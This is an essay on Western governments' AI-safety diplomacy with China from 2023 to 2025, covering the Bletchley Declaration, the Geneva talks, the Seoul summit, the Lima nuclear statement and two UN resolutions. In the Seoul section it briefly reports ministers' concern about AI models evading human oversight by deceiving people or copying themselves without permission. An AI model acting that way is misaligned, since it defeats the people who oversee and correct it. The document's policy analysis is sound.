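# Western governments' diplomacy with China on AI safety, 2023–2025

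## Britain's invitation to China and the Bletchley Declaration, 2023

Between 2023 and 2025, Western governments tried to bring China into agreements and talks about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Britain began the effort with a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI that year. In February 2025, China signed the closing statement of a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not.

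Little of this diplomacy produced law. Summits tend to end in a non-binding declaration, which governments endorse politically but which creates no legal duty and has no enforcement. After closed talks, each government publishes its own summary, or readout, and these can differ. When the UN General Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote, it means only that no member asked for one, and support for the text may vary widely. Two recurring practical aims are capacity-building and an incident channel. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries gain the skills, computing power and data they need to use and develop AI. An incident channel is an agreed line for one government to warn another quickly of a serious event involving an AI system.

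AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. In 2023 governments worried most about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their day. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and ministers were thinking about its successors. In a speech a week before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and even of human extinction. Such risks cross borders, because a model trained in one country can reach users in all the others, and a pathogen or malicious code made with its help can spread just as widely. In *China: National Security* (2023), an answer published by the UK Parliament, the science department called the safety risks of frontier AI "inherently international in nature".

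Relations with Beijing were poor when Britain invited China to the summit. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the summit, Washington tightened these export controls, and China's foreign ministry accused it of violating the principles of competition and a market economy, as Henshall reported in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023). Britain also had its own disputes with China. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), the government had excluded the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network and had joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the Microsoft Exchange breach of 2021. In September 2023, it emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March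 on suspicion of spying for China. He denied the allegations, HuffPost UK reported.

### The dispute over the invitation

The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation a week after the spying story broke. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it left out one of the leading nations in the technology. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* also reports his view that isolating the world's second-largest economy would be a mistake. He had visited Beijing the month before, the most senior British minister to do so in five years. Sunak made the same argument in October, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He admitted he could not be certain that the Chinese would come.

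Britain also had a self-interested reason to invite China. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world in AI regulation, but several G7 leaders looked likely to stay away from his summit. Chatham House pointed out that Chinese participation would make the summit more significant. Beijing did not want a token role, and the state newspaper China Daily published a commentary titled *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023).

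The opposition came mostly from Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him in the last week of October asking him to withdraw the invitation. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes the letter at length. Truss wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security" and had used technology to oppress millions. She also argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law".

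Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, objected instead to the signal Britain was sending, whatever China then did. He thought the invitation "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Not all of the party's critics of Beijing agreed. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quoted Bob Seely, an MP who had pressed for a tougher China policy, calling the invitation "broadly good news". Seely saw a risk that China would observe what others were doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before the conversation had started. The government had already planned something close to a compromise, with Chinese officials joining the first day and the second reserved for "like-minded" countries.

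### What the declaration asked of its signatories

On 1 November, the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", a threshold that rises as the technology improves. They also included narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. They named no models and set no figure for computing power, so a government could not look up which systems on its territory were covered. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that Baidu's ErnieBot still lagged behind ChatGPT, sometimes even on questions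 in Chinese. On a strict reading, few Chinese systems may therefore have qualified in 2023, and the clause giving frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, would have applied mainly to American companies.

The signatories agreed that the strongest models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This harm could come from intentional misuse, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system does something other than what people meant it to do. It was unusual for the United States and China to sign the same statement about losing control of AI, but Britain had not won a concession from China. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), released two weeks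 earlier, had already demanded that AI always remain "under human control" and called for testing according to levels of risk.

The signatories planned to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, and to each develop domestic policies to address those risks. To support the scientific work, they resolved to back an international network of research on frontier AI safety. On domestic policy, they recognised that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government could choose any safety measures it liked, even very weak ones, and still comply with the declaration. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times in a document of two or three pages, once directly before the word "act". The declaration sets no deadlines or reporting duties, and the only date it gives is 2024,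 when the signatories hoped to meet again.

Some participants had wanted stronger measures. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records discussions of giving voluntary commitments a legal basis, testing models during training, and presuming some models dangerous until proven safe. Participants left all of these for later meetings. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the only commitment that ministers reporting to the House of Lords attributed to the declaration itself was further collaboration on a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

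Truss's prediction is hard to test because the Bletchley Declaration contained so little that China could break. It created no caps, inspection regime or duty to notify. Its nearest thing to a measurable promise was continued scientific cooperation, and China did take part in that, as the history of the resulting scientific report shows. This counts somewhat against Truss, though keeping such an easy promise is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a demanding one. Her other argument is stronger. The signatories also affirmed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and recognised that the protection of human rights needed attention. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, told Henshall that China was using its computer vision research for surveillance at home, "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" in the international agreements it signs. But the declaration's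 wording on these values was also too loose for anyone to easily call China in breach.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that some people had argued Britain should not invite China, and others that it would never get an agreement with China. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right about the second group, since China signed the Bletchley Declaration. But the declaration requires so little of its signatories that it cannot settle whether Britain should have invited China.

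### Wu Zhaohui and the equal right to develop AI

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He shared a stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department had issued the new chip rules two weeks earlier. Wu offered cooperation on safety, and RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him calling for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". In a translation reported by Coulter, Sandle and James for Reuters, he also said that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and that AI technologies should be available to the public on open-source terms, which let anyone take and adapt them.

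Nearly all of this came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had launched on 18 October, the day after Washington tightened the chip controls. In that document, the line about equal rights is immediately followed by opposition to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Reuters did not quote Wu making such direct criticisms. But Bill Drexel, of the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, interpreted the remark about equal rights as a reference to the chip restrictions, and the order of the sentences in the initiative supports his reading. Drexel also noticed the open-source remark. China benefits from the open release of models, while some in the West were beginning to fear that it would help people misuse the most powerful ones.

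At the summit, the Chinese delegation asked for more representation of developing countries in AI governance and for narrowing what it called the intelligence gap, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. The declaration used softer language, welcoming policies to help developing countries strengthen AI capacity-building. Beijing, then, saw the right to develop AI and the control of its dangers as part of one discussion, while the summit's hosts had built their agenda around the dangers.

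### The second day

On 2 November Sunak announced what he called a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the government participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It also lists ten companies and company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Neither China's government nor any Chinese company took part.

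China was among 18 of the declaration's 28 countries missing from the testing statement. The others included India and Brazil but also the Netherlands and Spain, so absence was not in itself a mark of distrust. Still, the statement's wording left little room for Beijing. Governments would ensure that frontier models developed in their countries underwent outside evaluation before and after deployment, for risks including those to national security, and would work with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They would plan to share results with countries where a model would be used, if they could do so securely.

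These commitments were also statements of intent. The governments would "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding. However, Britain launched an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and the United States was setting up another. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. China had signed the more general Bletchley Declaration on the first day but was not part of the agreement for officials to examine models.

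It is less clear whether Britain excluded China from that arrangement or China declined to join. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that Sunak, when asked why China had not been invited to discuss testing, did not dispute the premise. He defended the partial invitation as normal British policy, which was to deal with Beijing where it could and guard against the risks. A day later, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that China's science ministry declined to say why it "did not agree to the proposal", which implies that it had received the proposal. Wu had called for testing the day before, so the obstacle was probably the other participants and the terms more than testing itself.

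Accounts also conflict on whether Wu attended the second day at all:

| Account | What it reports about 2 November |
|---|---|
| Forrest and Devlin, a week before | Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day |
| Sandle and colleagues, for Reuters, 2 November | China's representatives "were not included" in the day's talks |
| Quartz | China "did not attend the second day" |
| Reuters, 3 November | China's science ministry said Wu was present at the top-level ministerial meeting |
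| Hall and Ray, in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) | Wu was at the closed-door leaders' meetings, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time |

The first three accounts match the plan and what reporters could see. Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, as The Japan Times (2023) also reported. The ministry's claim is specific, and the British government could have denied it, but a spokesperson declined to comment on any country's participation. Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray, both fellows of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, support the ministry's claim. However, they wrote the following week and gave no source, so they may have been relying on the Reuters story.

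The accounts may be compatible, because Sunak's session was not the only meeting that day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises separate roundtables led by Cleverly, the deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden and the science secretary Michelle Donelan, but gives no attendance lists. Wu could have attended one of those and not Sunak's session on testing. Dowden had told Bloomberg TV the day before that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some of the meetings of like-minded countries. Wu was probably in some closed talks on 2 November. The evidence that he attended Sunak's own session comes from the Chinese ministry and from Hall and Ray.

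### The International AI Safety Report

China did join the second day's other agreement, in which all the countries at the summit agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) specified that the writers would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, and that an advisory panel of experts from the participating countries would comment. Sunak compared the idea to the UN's climate panel. The comparison slightly overstates the report's standing, since governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, while Bengio and his writers had the final say over their text.

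The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) came out in January 2025. Thirty countries had nominated members to its panel, as had the EU, the UN and the OECD. China's nominee was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, last updated that July, still included an American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce.

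*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition, published in February 2026, lists 29 nominating nations. The United States is the only country from the earlier list that is missing; China, Britain, France, Germany, India and Japan all remained. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to its contents or were withdrawing from international agreements more generally.

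Backing the report committed a government to very little, because the panel gave only technical feedback and the text does not necessarily represent the views of any state that supported it. China's involvement went beyond its nominee. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, was one of its writers. In October 2023, before the summit, Yao was among several Chinese academics who co-wrote a paper calling for stricter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel thought at the time that they might have cleared the paper with officials first.

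## The US–China talks in Geneva and the Seoul summit, 2024

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, on 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Their governments described the agreement differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) records that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among several areas for dialogue and cooperation, without mentioning risk or safety. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Washington could therefore interpret the agreement as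 covering only the dangers of AI, while Beijing could interpret it as covering anything related to AI, including chips.

Neither government gave a date or an agenda for the talks, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the result a "modest deliverable". Biden's team had also wanted to discuss nuclear weapons. The United States had already pledged on its own to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions and wanted China to do the same. But the two leaders set up no formal talks on AI in nuclear command, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Biden's aides said instead that his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

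The talks on AI risk took months to arrange. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and Wang agreed only in April 2024 to hold the first round, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

### The meeting in Geneva

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Two technology officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither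 government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

Before the Geneva talks, American officials told reporters not to expect an agreement. "We're not looking to develop a joint statement," one said, in Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*. The United States did not want joint research with China, and its "technology protection policies", which include the export controls, were "not up for negotiation". The officials said they were going anyway because intense competition made it more important to avoid miscalculation, and because some rules on AI might prove acceptable to every country.

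The Americans planned to explain how Washington was handling the risks of AI at home, through voluntary commitments from companies and required safety tests, according to *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024). They also wanted to complain that China's rapid deployment of AI, including in its military, often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The State Department had been pressing China for a nuclear pledge, but officials would not say whether the pledge would be a priority in Geneva.

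China's representatives wanted the United States to roll back its tightening limits on technology transfers, and they proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Washington had publicly ruled out both before the meeting.

### The two readouts

The two governments did not issue a joint statement after the talks. The White House published *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and Yang's department published the Chinese account in a social media post. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the full post, and the Chinese government's website carried an English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Quotations from the Chinese side below come from the CGTN version.

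| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Risks of AI | The two sides "exchanged perspectives" on safety and risk management | Both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks |
| Main complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | American "restrictions and repression" of China in AI |
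| International rules | Build global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Make the United Nations the "main channel" |
| What comes next | Keep "open lines of communication" on AI risk and safety | Keep implementing what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Only the Chinese readout includes a point of agreement, and it has little substance. Both governments had agreed to much more six months earlier, when they signed the Bletchley Declaration.

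Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. Geopolitechs thought the term probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The officials' remarks before the meeting suggest they also had military uses in mind. China's complaint was easier to identify, since Beijing had long objected to the chip controls.

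The disagreement over the United Nations was about who would write the rules. Keaten and Chan noted that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. According to China-US Focus, China wanted to keep American companies and the American government from having decisive influence, and to appeal to developing countries without leading AI firms. The United States put more effort into the G7, which does not include China.

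### Whether the talks had substance

Later accounts of the meeting are mostly unflattering. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Americans had arrived with high hopes, despite what officials had said in public. The Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said in an interview for the same article that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

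Several writers blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the same mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

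The list of participants only partly supports this. Yang's department handles general relations with the United States, whereas Chhabra and Center both specialised in technology. But China also sent people from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, and neither readout gives their names or expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also disputes the flattering view of the American team. It says technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva and that generalists ran the channel. The Woodside commitment may have added to the confusion. By May 2024 the White House was describing it as a promise to convene "government experts", but neither side's readout of Woodside had mentioned experts.

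Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which let the two sides arrive with different expectations about the agenda and outcomes. Better preparation might have spared the Americans a surprise, but it would not have removed the conflict, because China wanted relief from export controls and Washington refused to discuss it. Singer notes that the United States rejected any trade of "chips for safety" in 2024, and he thinks it was right. Without that trade, China had little to gain from the meeting beyond the conversation itself.

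Some people thought the talks were worthwhile. A week after the meeting, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, argued in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that it set a precedent for later talks and could reduce miscommunication. Sullivan, defending his own policy in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), conceded that the Geneva talks had produced no significant results, but said that both sides had identified "critical areas of risk that required further work", without naming them.

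Two years later, Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, made a more hard-headed case for talks. Quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she said that talking to Chinese officials shows the United States where China is going with AI and where it is failing. The United States can learn this without reaching an agreement, but it can learn only a little from one meeting.

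The Geneva talks did not create an incident channel, although the White House had affirmed a need for open lines of communication. China-US Focus doubted that a hotline would help much, because the two countries had had trouble with earlier crisis lines.

### The Seoul summit

A week after Geneva, on 21 and 22 May, South Korea and Britain held the follow-up to the Bletchley summit. They kept the earlier arrangement for China, inviting it only to the ministers' meeting on the second day, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank. The leaders met online on the first day and agreed the Seoul Declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as signatories. They are the same governments that had joined the testing agreement on the second day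 at Bletchley.

Chinese officials attended the ministers' session in person. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". But the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names 27 countries and the European Union, but not China. Some accounts wrongly count China as a signatory, perhaps confusing the statement with the safety commitments that 16 AI companies, at least one of them from China, had made the day before.

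The ministers went further than the Bletchley Declaration in describing the risks. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help "non-state actors" to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without precautions. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

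The statement set no threshold itself and did not oblige any government to stop a model that crossed one. The ministers only recognized their "role" in managing these risks and planned to share test methods "as appropriate". But signing it meant accepting that there should be shared limits, which Beijing had not done at Bletchley.

China seems to have given no public reason for staying out of the Seoul ministers' statement. The British government's announcement does not give one, and neither does *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024). China more likely objected to the forum than to the idea of grading risks, since Wu Zhaohui had called at Bletchley for testing based on risk levels. Eight days earlier in Geneva, China had said it wanted global standards to come mainly through the United Nations, whereas the Seoul ministers were proposing to draft them in a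 smaller group. The ministers also affirmed international human rights law and gave a central role to AI safety institutes, most of them in countries allied to the United States. These explanations are guesses, and Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are missing from the Seoul statement too.

In a statement of intent annexed to the Seoul Declaration, the ten countries and the European Union also set out an ambition to build an international network of AI safety institutes "among key partners". Its members might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents and develop tests together. By then Japan, South Korea and Canada had followed Britain and the United States in announcing institutes. The network launched in November 2024 without China, whose absence MacCarthy and Schonander regret. The country with the second most important AI industry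 was therefore not part of the group's practical work on testing advanced models.

### The nuclear statement in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

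This time the two accounts agreed closely. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) has almost the same wording on both points. The ministry's main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but leaves out military AI and the risks of AI systems.

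Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a similar promise at a separate summit in Seoul on military AI. There, 60 of about 100 countries pledged to keep human control "for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, *China's nuclear noncommitment*). When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Lima wording is narrower, which may have made it easier for China to accept. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the systems that warn of an attack or advise the people deciding.

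MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's, and the presidents provided no way to verify it. Sullivan admitted in Lima that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he valued the statement as a first step for two nuclear powers that had agreed on almost nothing in this area. He later wrote that it had taken more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China did not want to be seen breaking with Moscow.

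The private channel between Sullivan and Wang probably did more to produce the Lima statement than the AI talks did. By Sullivan's timing, the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the negotiations would have started by the time of Woodside, six months before the Geneva meeting. At that time, Biden's aides were leaving the nuclear question to Sullivan and Wang. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) instead treats the statement as the most significant result of the dialogue that began in Geneva.

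### Why no second round followed

In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, said that the United States was interested in continuing the talks. Sullivan and Wang discussed AI again in Beijing in late August. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk.

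Neither government appears to have explained why the second round never took place. One obvious reason is that time ran out. Donald Trump won the presidential election in early November, and Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurances that the new administration would continue any of this. Harjani had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

The Asia Society argues that the channel did not survive the change of president mainly because it ran through diplomats and White House staff, and no institution with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them had a stake in keeping it going. That helps explain the lack of talks after January 2025, but not why the two governments did not meet between August 2024 and Trump's inauguration. They did not agree to new talks until May 2026.

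## The two United Nations resolutions of 2024 and what grew out of them

In 2024 the United States and China each proposed a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's. A country that co-sponsors a draft publicly backs it but takes on no obligation. All 193 UN members sit in the Assembly, including the many developing countries that were not represented at Bletchley. Its resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations that do not legally bind governments, whereas the Security Council can pass resolutions that do, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted. The Assembly has more power over the UN itself, where it can create a new body, appoint its members or ask the secretary-general for a report.

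The United States proposed the first resolution, and its ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been working since December 2023 to win China's support. Her diplomats took comments from 120 countries, and developing countries had passages added on AI's threat to jobs and on the need for electricity and broadband. China was not among the 55 sponsors listed on the draft of 11 March 2024. It joined at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/265 on 21 March, with more than 120 co-sponsors.

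China's own resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors. This time the United States was the "last-minute addition" to the list, Zhang (2024) reported in *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*.

The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, but both governments overstated what this meant. Thomas-Greenfield said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) described "over 140 countries saying yes", although these countries had sponsored the resolution rather than voted for it.

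### What the two texts contain

The United States led the UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), and China led *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024).

| Subject | Resolution 78/265, led by the United States | Resolution 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
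| Safety | Encourages testing and risk reduction before deployment, and ways for users to report incidents and misuse | Stresses that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but proposes no testing |
| Human rights | Calls on governments to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Calls for respect for human rights, but does not ask governments to give up any systems |
| Development | Funding, infrastructure and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Much the same, plus joint laboratories, training courses and capacity-building centres |
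| Military uses | Left out | Left out |

Even the stronger safety passages in 78/265 are only encouragements, to be followed "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. The resolution's list of risks includes discrimination, invasions of privacy, accidents and malicious actors, but omits biotechnology and loss of human control, which the United States and China had both recognised at Bletchley four months earlier. The resolution had far more supporters than the Bletchley Declaration but said less about the gravest dangers. A note from the American Society of International Law, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), points out that the resolution creates no rules and does not start a process for drafting a binding agreement.

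The human rights clause looks like China's larger concession, given its use of AI for surveillance, but Beijing could sponsor the clause and still maintain that it did not apply to China. The Assembly did not name any systems that break human rights law or give anyone the job of identifying them.

Both governments were also discussing military AI elsewhere. The United States was gathering support for its own non-binding declaration, which 54 countries had backed by October 2024. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, said China was taking part in negotiations in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. He also expressed "broad support" for a possible Assembly resolution on military AI, according to Lederer (2024) in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*.

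China got less than it wanted on the role of the UN. In Geneva in May, it had called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and Fu told reporters in July that the resolution was meant to highlight the UN's central role. But the text supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in "international development cooperation", and describes its role in AI capacity-building as "important".

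### The "non-discriminatory" business environment

In the sixth paragraph of 78/311, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment across the life cycle" of AI systems. The resolution defines that life cycle to include development, sale and procurement. American export controls treat buyers differently by country, so a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips to train a model could say it faces discrimination. In the preamble, the Assembly also notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder the development of AI. This resembles a milder version of the complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" in China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

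Fu himself made the connection to American policy on the day of the adoption. He criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said such measures did not fit the principle of an inclusive business environment and urged Washington to lift them. The rule would limit investment rather than exports, but the same argument applies to export controls.

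The United States could still sponsor the resolution without giving up much. The paragraph names no country or product, and the resolution supports technology transfer only on terms that both sides accept. The United States also defends its chip controls largely on military grounds, and the resolution does not cover military uses. China could now quote the paragraph when criticizing the controls, but the resolution gave it no means of changing them.

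The two governments also described the relationship between the resolutions differently. Fu called them complementary, the American one being "more general" and the Chinese one focused on capacity-building. Nate Evans, a spokesman for the US mission, said that negotiators had shaped the Chinese text to "further the vision and approach the U.S. set out in March".

The wording gives Evans some support. The Chinese-led text reaffirms 78/265 and repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase from an executive order by Biden. Both resolutions also begin their lists of decisions with the same promise, to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries".

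### Common ground or competition

Lederer wrote that the two countries were "determined to be key players" in shaping AI but had been cooperating on these first steps. Bloomberg emphasised the rivalry more, calling the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic" and part of a "tug of war" in which each side wanted to write the rules and portray the other as a destabilising force.

The common ground was mostly on development. Both governments were willing to say that poorer countries should have better access to AI, and neither had to change its policies to say so. They added nothing to what they had already agreed about catastrophic risks.

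Competition explains the two resolutions better than agreement does, since Washington and Beijing could have put everything into one text if they had agreed. Developing countries did not have to choose between the two. Fu presented the Chinese draft on behalf of 18 other countries, and five of them (Brazil, Sierra Leone, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Zambia) had been among the first sponsors of the American one. The rivalry may have helped developing countries, since both powers sought their support by promising assistance, though neither resolution committed any money to it.

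### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it they committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The secretary-general's advisory body on AI had recommended the panel, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

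The Assembly established the panel in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The dialogue is a forum where every government can discuss AI. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules or inspect laboratories.

By then Trump was president, and the United States had turned against this kind of work at the UN. The day before the dialogue's opening meeting in September 2025, his science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes both meetings.

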